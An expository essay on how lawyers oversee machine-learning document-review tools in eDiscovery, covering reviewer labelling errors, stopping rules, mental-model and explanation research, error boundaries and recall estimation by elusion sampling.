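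The tool can influence the reviewer in turn. Harbison and colleagues had the impression that uncertain, low-scoring documents made the barristers lose track of the criteria, and that batches full of relevant documents made them more willing to accept doubtful ones. These observations come from one project, not a controlled experiment, but they give a lawyer a reason to reread the criteria during a long review.

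If a lawyer deliberately narrows the definition of relevance in the third week, the training set still contains labels from the first two weeks, which follow the old definition. Someone has to correct the ones that no longer apply, or the software will keep learning from both definitions.

Reviewers' judgements can also limit how well any tool appears to perform. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that the generative tool Relativity aiR had found 88% of the relevant documents in a set of 45,004 from opioid litigation, compared with 64% for Relativity's feedback-trained tool. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out that the 64% included only documents that junior contract lawyers had also marked relevant. Those lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the senior expert accepted, so even a perfect tool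 would have scored about 66%. When the documents they had rejected were included, the feedback-trained tool's recall was 97%, though it had by then selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents.

The same paper offers some evidence that a classifier can reduce the effect of its trainers' mistakes. The researchers trained one on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels and compared its choices with the senior expert's. Of the documents that either the classifier or the expert marked relevant, 36% were marked relevant by both, compared with 32% for the contract lawyers and the expert. The difference is small, and the expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the result may not hold in other cases.

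### Documents that surface late

The tool can only search for the kinds of documents that its labels cover. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 paper gives the example of a collection with a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, in which 1% of each are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include, on average, about ten relevant emails but only one relevant spreadsheet. It would have a 37% chance of including no relevant spreadsheets. The software might then treat being a spreadsheet as a sign of irrelevance.

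Continuous active learning can recover from this, because once it runs out of relevant emails it moves on to documents that resemble them less. A spreadsheet that shares some words with the emails will then rise up the list. One that shares none may appear very late, or the reviewers may stop before they reach it. An expert who knows that traders kept their forecasts in spreadsheets can avoid the problem by finding one and labelling it on the first day.

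A classifier may not often miss a whole kind of relevant document. In the TREC Total Recall Track, a research exercise held in 2015 and 2016, assessors sorted the relevant emails on 34 topics into 348 subtopics. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, report that when the standard version of continuous active learning reached its stopping point, it had found about 95% of the relevant documents overall and, on average, about 95% of those in each subtopic. But the assessors could sort only documents that someone had found, and the organisers had found them partly with similar software. A kind of document that every method missed would not show up in these figures.

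As relevant documents run out, fewer of the tool's suggestions are relevant, and many reviewers treat this falling yield as the signal to stop. In the Irish case, the rule was to stop once fewer than 5% of the documents in three consecutive batches of 200 were relevant. With continuous active learning, estimated recall under this rule ranged from 0.56 on one request to 0.93 on another. Reviewers cannot tell from the yield alone whether it fell because the relevant documents are gone, because the remaining ones look different from those already labelled, or because the reviewers have become stricter.

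Grossman and Cormack advise continuing the review until the few relevant documents still appearing are neither important nor new in kind. A subject expert is well placed to judge this. If a later check finds important documents that the review missed, the lawyer can add them to the training set and restart the loop. Researchers are still working on better stopping rules, as in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026).

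### Learning to train a tool

People seem to pick up some of this knowledge by training a tool and studying its mistakes. *Dancing with the AI Devil* (Mikhail, Roegiest and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with nine users of Kira, a system that finds clauses in contracts. Five had a legal background and four were experts in other fields. Users highlight example passages, the software trains a model on them, and users can then see which passages the model found correctly, flagged wrongly or missed.

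Users' habits changed with experience. They often highlighted more text than they would have for a human colleague, hoping to give the software context. They later learned when the extra text made the model include too much. They also split complicated concepts into narrower ones. One user listed which scanning errors the model could handle, then added examples of the ones it couldn't. Another said that "you need consistency to be able to train a model".

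None of this required knowledge of the algorithm, and Mikhail and colleagues accept that users may never want to understand it. But all of the users found the accuracy scores comforting, even though they had trouble saying exactly what the scores meant. The study is limited as evidence because most of its authors worked for the company that made Kira, and they relied on what users told them without measuring whether the models improved.

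### Whether experts need to steer the search

The Total Recall Track also produced evidence that experts can leave much of the searching to the software. In 2016, teams looked for emails on 34 topics among about 290,000 from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida. Fully automatic systems received only a short description of each topic, while human-assisted teams could also run their own searches and read whatever they liked. The score was the share of the relevant emails a team had found once it had submitted as many emails as there were relevant ones. The automatic baseline, a form of continuous active learning, scored 0.71, and the two human-assisted teams scored 0.67 and 0.51.

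Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) acknowledge in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* that the gap between 0.71 and 0.67 could be chance. But the second-placed team had read an average of more than a hundred documents per topic before its official count began. When the researchers gave the other two entries an equal allowance, the scores became 0.79, 0.67 and 0.61, and the automatic system's lead was statistically significant. When relevance was judged by a majority vote of three other assessors, the second-placed team was slightly ahead, 0.67 to 0.63, which could also be chance. That team, the e-Discovery Team (2017), presented the exercise as proof of its method in "Once Again Proving the Effectiveness of Our Standard Method".

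The organisers had built the winning baseline, and two commercial teams are a small sample of skilled searchers. Still, the organisers had expected the best human-assisted team to win comfortably, and none did. With a good tool, an expert's hand-picked searches may therefore add little.

The "automatic" system still relied on human judgement, so the result does not show that the expert's judgement adds little. Only the choice of documents was automatic. Every document the system submitted received a relevance label based on decisions that human assessors had made beforehand. Those labels were also more dependable than a lawyer's would be in a real case, because the simulated reviewer always gave the same document the same label, without fatigue or changes in its definition of relevance. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the automatic system would have done if reviewer J had supplied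 the labels.

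## Whether knowing how a system works helps people operate it

The people who trained Kira's clause-finding models learned by trial and error, without knowing the algorithm. They might have learned faster, or built better models, if someone had explained it first. Psychologists have tested that idea for decades by teaching some people how a device works and others only how to use it, then comparing what the two groups can do. Many early experiments used control panels and simulated factories. Later ones used software that learns from its user, which is closer to document review.

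### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) warned that researchers were using the term so loosely that it could become just another word for knowledge. They proposed defining a mental model as what lets a person describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict what it will do next.

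Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, distinguish functional mental models from structural ones. People with a functional model know how to use a system but not how it works in detail, while those with a structural model know how and why it works, which gives them more information to work with when it fails. A structural model is a form of technical understanding. A functional model overlaps with behavioural understanding, but a person can know how to use a tool without knowing where it errs.

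A mental model can be wrong or incomplete. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, call an explanation sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. The same terms can describe a mental model. Suppose a lawyer knows only that a feedback-trained classifier adds up word weights. Her model is sound but very incomplete, since she doesn't know that her own labels decide which documents she sees next. A colleague who can describe every stage of the review, but thinks the classifier ranks documents by their single most telling word, has a more complete model that is partly unsound.

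### A control panel with and without its inner layout

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) provides the clearest evidence that knowing how a system works helps people operate it. Forty people learned to make a light flash on a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. Half learned the operating procedures by rote.

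The other half first learned a story about how the panel worked inside. In the story, the panel controlled a weapon on the starship from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through an energy booster into a main and a secondary accumulator. The knob selected which accumulator fed the weapon, and each accumulator had its own firing button. These participants studied a diagram of the layout and had to pass a quiz on it. Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

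The story was fiction, since a laboratory computer ran the panel, but it correctly described how the controls and lights depended on one another. It did not explain how a booster or an accumulator works.

| Measure | Learned by rote | Learned the layout first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after one week | 71% | 79% |
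| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Shortcuts taken after one week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |

Kieras and Bovair put the typical improvement at about 20%, but knowing the layout made a much larger difference to how often people took shortcuts. They had deliberately made four of the procedures inefficient by including the whole firing sequence even when the lights showed from the start that it would fail. People who knew the layout could see why some steps were useless and were three times as likely to skip them.

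Participants spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the layout and then saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so their training took longer overall. They also had the diagram on the wall while they practised, which may explain part of their speed. It does not explain their better test results, because the experimenters took it down before the tests.

Knowing the layout also encouraged people to give up too early. In 28% of their errors, they never pressed the firing button because they were wrongly convinced that the device could not work, compared with 5% of errors among people who had learned by rote. Similarly, an overseer who half-remembers how a tool works could wrongly conclude that it cannot handle some kind of document, and then reject correct labels.

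They also missed an inference they could have drawn from the layout. In one malfunction, the light for the main accumulator was on but the weapon would not fire. The weapon itself must have been broken, so switching to the secondary accumulator was pointless. About 80% of the people who knew the layout tried it anyway, compared with 90% of those who had learned by rote.

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the layout helped because people could use it to work out the procedures and reconstruct any they had forgotten. To test this, they asked ten new people to think aloud while finding out how to make the light flash, without teaching them any procedures. The five who had learned the layout all began with the main accumulator and needed an average of 7.4 actions, against a minimum of 7. Four of the other five began with the secondary accumulator and needed an average of 26 actions, against a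 minimum of 5.

In the recordings, participants who knew the layout explained their actions by where the power was going. The others worked from left to right or tried every combination, and some concluded that the device was random or that the experimenters were changing the rules. Those who did not know the layout averaged 23.1 actions per malfunction in the first round, against 9.2 for those who did. Practice closed this gap, with averages of 8.2 and 8.4 by the participants' last round, but time ran out before three of the five could handle every malfunction correctly and without hesitation.

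The results fit Kieras and Bovair's initial hypothesis that knowing how a device works helps only if the user can infer from it what to do. This knowledge can be shallow and incomplete. People place overseas telephone calls without knowing how the network switches them, because the procedure is short and obvious from the telephone. If the hypothesis is right, knowing the mechanism should help most when the user has no learned procedure to follow, because the device is new or has broken down, the goal is unusual, or the user has forgotten the procedure.

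A fact about an algorithm is worth teaching to an overseer if a user could infer from it something to do or check. This test is more useful for deciding what an overseer should learn than the general claim that understanding helps. For example, latent semantic indexing gives each document a single average position, and a lawyer who knows this can infer that long documents should be split. The equation for singular value decomposition would give the lawyer little to act on or check.

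### Principles and procedures in a simulated factory

Two years later, an experiment on a more complicated system gave a much less encouraging result. Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, used PLANT, a computer simulation of a production process. The operator supervises fluid flowing through a series of tanks joined by valves, and tries to produce as much as possible while valves and other parts fail (Jelsma and Bijlstra, 1990, *Process*).

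All participants received minimal instructions. One group received nothing more, a second also received procedures (guidelines for operating the plant), a third also received principles (an account of the plant's dynamic relationships), and a fourth received both. All four groups then operated the plant in a variety of situations, including familiar and unfamiliar failures.

In the experiment reported in Morris's dissertation, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), a written test at the end confirmed that the teaching had given the groups different knowledge. People who had received procedures controlled the plant more steadily, but the principles had no apparent effect on performance. None of the teaching affected how much people produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures, even in the fourth group, which also learned how the principles and procedures were related.

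Neither theory nor procedures raised production in the experiment, although people often treat the result as a reason to prefer procedures. Morris did recommend putting theory into training programmes only with care. Finding no effect also does not rule out a modest one.

In 1977 Shepherd and colleagues compared three ways of training people to diagnose faults from a plant's control panel. Some trainees only practised, some also heard a simplified account of how the plant worked, and some learned diagnostic rules in addition to that account. The rules helped trainees diagnose faults they had not met before, but the account alone did not. Rouse and Morris list this among five studies of process control, one of them their own, in which teaching theory did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

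Their review found similar results in other fields. In studies of electronics repair, scores on tests of theory did not predict how well people found faults. In a 1959 study, technicians knew the most theory and were worst at troubleshooting immediately after their training. Three years later, they knew less theory but were better at troubleshooting. In two studies of mathematics teaching, people who had learned general principles were better at answering questions about the mathematics than people who had learned methods of calculation, but worse at solving problems.

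A quiz on how a tool works may therefore be a poor measure of how well a person will supervise it. Theory remains popular in training partly because it is convenient. Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, observes that a trainer can easily fill a classroom session with a diluted version of the chemistry and physics behind a plant's design. Shepherd wanted to keep such lessons but teach the knowledge alongside the practice in which trainees would use it. The same criticism applies to a course that explains an algorithm to lawyers months before they have to apply it in a case.

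### Whether inference explains the difference

Kieras and Bovair's hypothesis can account for much of this. Their layout had a handful of parts, each corresponding to a switch or a light. A person who saw that the booster's light was off could conclude in one step that the weapon would not fire. In PLANT, fluid levels affected one another across a network of tanks. Someone who knew the relationships still had to work out which valve to adjust while the levels kept changing. The hypothesis predicts that the principles would not help people who couldn't work out an action from them in time.

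It also fits the technicians who forgot their theory and improved. Kieras and Bovair point out that full experts usually have a good model of a system and also know many procedures, so people can easily credit the model with success that came from the procedures. Over three years of repairs, the technicians would have learned procedures for most of the faults they met.

The hypothesis could become too easy to defend, because whenever a lesson in theory fails, someone can say afterwards that people could not infer the procedures from it. To test it properly, researchers could first give people the theory without the procedures and see whether they can work out the right actions, as in the think-aloud study, and only then predict whether the theory will improve performance. For a document-review tool, this would mean explaining the algorithm to a few lawyers and asking what they would now do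 differently. If they can't say, the explanation probably won't help their colleagues.

Even with such a test, the hypothesis would not explain some results. The people who tried the secondary accumulator when the weapon was broken had passed a quiz on everything they needed to know to see that this was pointless. Evidently, people don't always make the inferences they are able to make. Rouse and Morris offer a possible reason. In experiments on puzzles and mathematics, people often failed to apply a clue or principle to a new problem unless someone told them when it would be useful. A lawyer who has learned that a search tool works from the vocabulary of one collection may also need to be told to repeat the tests whenever new documents arrive.

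Unfamiliar faults are a larger difficulty for the hypothesis, which predicts that knowing the mechanism should help most with them because nobody has taught a procedure for them. In the think-aloud study, every malfunction was new to the participants, and those who knew the layout needed far fewer attempts. In PLANT, however, principles made no difference to the diagnosis of unfamiliar failures, and in Shepherd and colleagues' experiment, rules helped with new faults and theory did not. In another experiment on fault-finding in a simulated plant, trainees who had learned a technical account of the plant did better than those who had learned diagnostic rules of thumb, but only on new faults of a kind they had already practised. Neither group could solve new faults of a different kind.

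Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "unfamiliar". The control panel could fail in only eight ways, all involving parts on the diagram. A new fault can also involve something the trainee's model doesn't cover, and then knowing the model gives no starting point. This is a serious limit for overseers, because technical understanding seemed most valuable in conditions that a record of past errors doesn't cover. The evidence supports the value of that understanding for new combinations of known parts, such as a misspelled name in a tool that matches exact words. It gives little reason to expect an overseer who knows the basic algorithm to diagnose a failure elsewhere, such as in the software that converts scanned pages to text.

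### Explaining a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues studied this question using software that, unlike switches and valves, learns from the person who operates it. They built AuPair, an internet radio service that people used at home for five days. A user named an artist, and AuPair played similar music. The user could then correct it by rating songs, saying that a song was too mellow, or telling it to prefer or avoid music that fit a certain description. Of the 62 participants, only one reported any familiarity with computer science.

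All the participants had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. Thirty of them, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how it worked. They learned, for example, that it treated two artists as similar if people described them in similar words, and where it found those descriptions. The researchers chose this material by going through everything a user could do and describing how the recommender would respond, so they in effect selected the facts worth teaching under Kieras and Bovair's hypothesis.

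The researchers assigned the extra tutorial at random, so differences between the groups can be attributed to it. The tutorial clearly improved comprehension, which the researchers tested with six questions. For each one, people read a goal and chose which of four actions would best achieve it. Those who had received the extra tutorial did better both immediately afterwards and five days later. Because they had to choose actions, the tutorial must have taught them more than facts about the mechanism. People who didn't receive it did not improve significantly after five days of using the system.

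The extra tutorial did not make people significantly more satisfied with the music. Its effect on confidence is less certain. Of the 30 people who received it, 22 became more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 who did not. Kulesza and colleagues found that 22 of 30 was significantly more than half, but a direct comparison of the two groups falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

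The paper's larger claim, that better mental models help people correct a recommender, rests on correlations. People whose comprehension scores rose most over the five days found adjusting AuPair more worth the effort and spent less time doing it. But the change in scores explained only 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort, and its correlation with satisfaction fell just short of statistical significance. People's understanding of AuPair at the end did not predict their satisfaction.

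Kulesza and colleagues did not randomly assign people to improve their understanding during the week, so success may have led to understanding rather than the reverse. Someone whose adjustments happened to work may have learned from them and enjoyed the process. Kulesza and colleagues reply that, without the extra tutorial, people who made more adjustments did not improve more. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the tutorial may have allowed people to learn from their adjustments.

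The study is also hard to apply to oversight. Only the listener can judge whether a song suits them, so AuPair had no correct answers against which to measure anyone's corrections. The experiment shows that a short explanation can help ordinary users better understand a learning system, but not whether they would catch more of its errors.

### Covering the whole system or describing one part exactly

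A fifteen-minute explanation of how a tool works must leave something out. Kulesza and colleagues studied what to include in 2013, with 17 people and a new music recommender. The recommender found artists by looking for listeners with similar tastes, then chose among those artists' songs using 100 decision trees, each of which applied a series of tests to features such as tempo and loudness. Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said why they thought the recommender had chosen each one.

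The researchers varied soundness by showing some people a sample of the real trees and others a simplified version, which at its simplest mentioned only one feature. They varied completeness by adding or removing material, such as a flow chart of the whole process.

People who received the most sound and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores for understanding, although the researchers had expected so much detail to overwhelm them. People with sound but incomplete explanations got some of the worst scores. They often went back to the difficult pages of decision trees and still had many questions about why the recommender chose particular songs. People with complete but oversimplified explanations understood best how the recommender chose artists, but they trusted the explanations least. One of them could not see why loudness kept coming up when the computer could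 have used energy or anything else.

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that covering the whole process matters more than explaining each part in detail, so designers who have to cut something should simplify the details first. The finding is tentative because each group had only four or five people, and the study measured understanding, not performance. Still, the advice is plausible for document review. A lawyer may know exactly how a classifier computes its scores without realising that a keyword filter had already removed relevant documents. A rough outline of all the stages would help that lawyer more than the details of the scoring.

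### Mistaken confidence in one's own understanding

People can become more confident that they understand a system without understanding it better. On their first day with AuPair, people who had not received the extra tutorial rated their confidence that they knew how it worked at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for those who had. By the fifth day, the confidence of the group without the tutorial had risen to 5.25, practically equal to the other group's, but its comprehension scores had not significantly improved.

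The 2013 study found that people also fill gaps in their understanding with guesses. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although everyone had a sheet listing all the information it used. One participant read that sheet several times and still asked whether the computer used the lyrics. Lawyers could easily make the same mistake with a review tool, for instance by assuming that it uses the sender's identity when it only processes the text of a message.

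Psychologists call a more general form of this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how each device works, they rated their understanding lower. People overestimated their understanding of how things work much more than their knowledge of facts or procedures. One likely reason is that people who don't know a procedure find out quickly when they try it and fail. Ordinary legal work seldom requires anyone to explain how a classifier works.

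Explanations of individual results can also make people think they understand an AI tool better than they do. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues showed people without technical training how much each factor had contributed to particular predictions, and let them work out for themselves how the model behaved overall. The participants became less sure that they understood the model after the researchers questioned them about it. A reviewer who reads fifty such explanations may likewise feel familiar with a tool but be unable to predict accurately how it will handle the next document.

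Explanations can also lead people to accept wrong advice. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this with an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. The tasks included judging whether product reviews were positive and answering law-school admission test questions. The AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so they did not help people rely on it more appropriately.

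In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues replied that explanations can reduce this over-reliance if they make checking the AI's answers worth the effort. They ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers when a maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation was easy to check. Larger payments for correct answers also made people rely less on wrong advice. They argue that people ignore explanations when reading them takes about as much effort as doing the task, and accepting the answer is easier than either.

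The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that a useful explanation in document review is one the lawyer can check quickly. A tool that quotes the sentence behind its label lets the lawyer check the label against the document in a few seconds. A list of forty word weights looks more technical, but checking it takes longer than reading the email. Neither explanation helps the lawyer find relevant documents that the tool set aside.

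An organisation could expose the illusion of explanatory depth by asking its overseers to write out how their tool reaches a result, as Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain how a zip works. It would learn more by asking them to predict how the tool will label some new documents and then comparing their predictions with its output, which would also show whether they know where it makes mistakes.

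## Knowing where a tool makes mistakes

To predict a tool's mistakes, an overseer needs to know its error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Someone with a good functional model (how to use the tool) or structural model (how it works inside) may still not know where this boundary lies. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish it from the decision boundary, which separates the documents a tool labels relevant from those it labels irrelevant. An overseer may therefore be able to predict which label the tool will choose without knowing whether that label will be right.

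### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose two tools each label 1,000 documents and get 900 right. Tool A makes all 100 of its errors on the 150 chat messages, while tool B's errors are spread evenly across all the documents. A lawyer with time to recheck 150 documents can catch all of tool A's errors by reading the chat messages. With tool B, the lawyer will catch about 15 errors, whichever 150 documents they pick. Both tools are 90% accurate overall, but tool A is right on only a third of the chat messages and on all of the other documents.

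In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) propose two numbers for deciding whether an error pattern is worth teaching to users. Coverage is the share of the tool's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it. For tool A, the pattern "chat messages" has a coverage of 100% and an error ratio of 2, because it includes all 100 wrong labels and 50 right ones. The pattern "business documents" might also cover every error, but with an error ratio of only 0.11 it would not help the lawyer find them. A very narrow pattern, such as one trader's messages on one afternoon, can have a high error ratio but cover almost none of the errors.

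### Learning the boundary by trial and error

Bansal and colleagues studied how people find an error boundary when nobody describes it to them. They hired 25 workers for each version of the experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned them nothing.

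The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin. At these rates, accepting an answer pays only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on those. The worker then lost money on several small blue circles before overriding Marvin on those too. After one more mistake, the worker realised that colour didn't matter, and made few mistakes after about the 45th object. A lawyer could similarly conclude that a tool misreads one trader's emails when it misreads all emails typed on a phone.

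Workers earned more when the boundary was simpler, with Marvin erring on one combination of features (such as red squares) rather than two (such as red squares and small circles). Their earnings also generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, since workers had more possible patterns to consider.

Workers also found the pattern harder to learn when Marvin's mistakes were less consistent. When it was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects in the problem group and always right about objects outside it, workers still improved with practice. When it was also wrong about 15% of the objects outside the group, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half.

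The payments may explain part of that last result. Outside the problem group, accepting Marvin's answer was worth 4 cents when Marvin was always right, but only 1 cent on average when Marvin was wrong 15% of the time. A cautious worker who always pressed the button therefore gave up little, and may still have known where most of the errors were.

Two features of the experiment probably make learning look easier than it is in practice. The researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers, who were the most likely to have learned nothing. Workers also found out immediately whether each decision was right. A lawyer who accepts a tool's label may never find out, especially if nobody reads the documents given that label.

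### Telling people where a tool errs

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told some people directly which types of case an AI handled badly. They recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers along with warnings that gave the AI's accuracy on those types of case.

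Each person judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but only two of five in one problem group and one of five in another. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, though it was right on only 22 of the 30 items, or 73%.

On the hotel reviews and the birds, people who received warnings were more accurate than people working alone. The 95% interval for the improvement was 6 to 22 percentage points for the reviews and almost nothing to 16 for the birds. There was no significant difference on the satellite images, perhaps because people working alone already got about 90% right. But people with warnings were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without them, so the experiments are weak evidence that the warnings themselves improved overall accuracy.

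The warnings helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes. People who also saw the warnings did no worse than people with no AI.

The warnings made no significant difference in the problem groups of hotel reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Yet a review could only be genuine or fake, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer in the worse group would have been right four times out of five. Likewise, the people who knew the layout of Kieras and Bovair's control panel failed to draw an obvious conclusion from it. A warning to a lawyer should probably include both an error rate and an instruction, such as "read all the chat messages yourself".

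People can also apply a warning too widely. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people, doctoral students in language processing and their friends, the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. Before and after the lesson, participants decided whether they would use the model for each of the same 20 exam questions. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating its failures. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. They seem to have applied some of the lesson's descriptions to questions that did not clearly fit them.

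The study had no comparison group, and twenty questions are too few to give reliable figures for single subjects. Still, a lawyer who hears that a tool makes mistakes with informal language could easily make the same mistake and reject correct labels just because an email is friendly.

### Predicting outputs and predicting errors

Marvin's errors followed a rule that the researchers could write in one line. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) tested whether people can also predict complicated software. Each of 1,250 online participants in the United States saw a social media feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation of how the algorithm worked. After some practice with feedback, they predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

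The researchers expected people to succeed only if the idea behind an algorithm was available (it came readily to mind), compact (it formed a single concept), and aligned (the person and the algorithm would apply it in the same way). Participants averaged 85% on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other twenty. The lowest result among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the twenty was 61.6%.

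The complexity of the software made surprisingly little difference to whether people could predict its rankings. They could predict a ranking by writing quality, even though a large language model produced the scores, but not a ranking by the share of punctuation marks that were commas, because hardly anyone thought of commas. Computing that share takes only a few lines of code.

Some of the gap arises because the researchers made several of the algorithms "unaligned" by adding random noise that nobody could have predicted. The result for commas doesn't have this problem, and it counts against the assumption that a simple tool is easy to oversee.

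The study's results are encouraging for predicting what a language model will do, but less so for predicting its errors. If a tool applies a concept as the lawyer does, the lawyer can predict its labels by asking how they would label the documents themselves. This method can predict most labels correctly but will miss every error, because the errors are the documents the tool labels differently from the lawyer.

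People may also notice how often a tool fails more readily than where it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and these were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

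Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents when the errors fell on easy diagrams and 25 when they fell on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. The averages can't show whether people had learned the pattern, because someone who bid less for easy diagrams and more for hard ones could have the same average as someone who had noticed nothing.

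The participants also adjusted their bids cautiously. The tool succeeded on 90%, 70% or 50% of the diagrams they watched. If it performed the same way in the bidding stage, the expected reward would be 20 cents lower for the worst group than for the best, but bids were only 6 cents lower. Participants wrote their own instructions in that stage, so doubts about their own skill may have influenced the bids. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier work has compared different patterns of AI errors.

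### Measuring what a search missed

Lawyers have to measure the tool's errors because they don't get a payment or a penalty after each document. *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (Guruli, 2026) describes the usual method, an elusion test. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents that the software marked as not relevant and count how many are relevant.

Suppose a review has found 800 relevant documents and left 90,000 unread. The lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 unread documents and find three relevant ones. That is 0.2% of the sample, and 0.2% of 90,000 is 180. If the review missed 180 documents and found 800, its recall is 800 out of 980, or 82%.

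This estimate is based on three documents, and the sample could easily have contained one or seven by chance. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated with a method whose ranges contain the true value for at least 95% of samples.

| | Best case in the interval | Estimate | Worst case in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant share of unread documents | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.58% |
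| Relevant documents missed | 37 | 180 | 525 |
| Recall | 96% | 82% | 60% |

A lawyer who reports "82% recall" without the interval may be describing an excellent search or a rather poor one. Reading four times as many documents would still leave a wide interval. If a sample of 6,000 contained 12 relevant documents, the estimate would still be 82%, with an interval from about 72% to 90%.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers judged every sampled document correctly. If they missed one relevant document and the true count was four, the estimated recall would fall by five percentage points, to 77%.

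An elusion test estimates how much the search missed, but the lawyer can learn very little from three documents about what kinds it missed. To find out where the tool makes mistakes, the lawyer has to sample the kinds of documents where errors seem likely. Suppose 3,000 of the unread documents are chat messages, and 60 of those are relevant. The random sample of 1,500 would contain about 50 chat messages, and there is a 36% chance that none of them would be relevant. A separate sample of 400 chat messages would contain about eight relevant ones, enough for the lawyer to see that the tool misses relevant chat messages.

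Blair and Maron used a similar approach in the 1985 experiment that showed how far lawyers had overestimated their recall. They sampled the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents that the searches had missed, because a random sample of all the unretrieved documents would have contained few relevant ones. The lawyers then judged the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them.

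The search missed documents in a pattern that the lawyers could understand. A search for "accident" would miss letters whose writers had called it an "incident" or an "event". The lawyers could not tell from the documents they had retrieved which other words they should have tried.

A lawyer can use checks like these to learn about the tool as well as to test its work. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) advises that lawyers supervising AI in privilege review, the search for confidential legal communications, need a working understanding of how the tool works and what its limitations are. It adds that its recommended quality checks do much to meet that requirement.

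### Language models in document review

A recent test of a language model in document review shows that users can learn to expect some kinds of error more easily than others. In Redgrave's June 2026 study of opioid documents, Relativity aiR had 88% recall but only 29% precision, which means it flagged about 250 irrelevant documents for every 100 relevant ones.

In *Results Are In*, written for Relativity's website, study leader Robert Keeling attributes the low precision partly to the scarcity of relevant documents. About 7% of the opioid documents were relevant, and he notes that precision tends to fall in any review when relevant documents are rare. Cormack and Grossman are not convinced, because older methods reached precision between 67% and 88% on TREC Legal Track topics where at most 1.5% of the documents were relevant.

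The difficulty of the legal question may be a better explanation. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Many documents about selling opioids would not meet that test. The study covered only one legal matter and one attempt at writing the tool's instructions, so it does not show which explanation is right.

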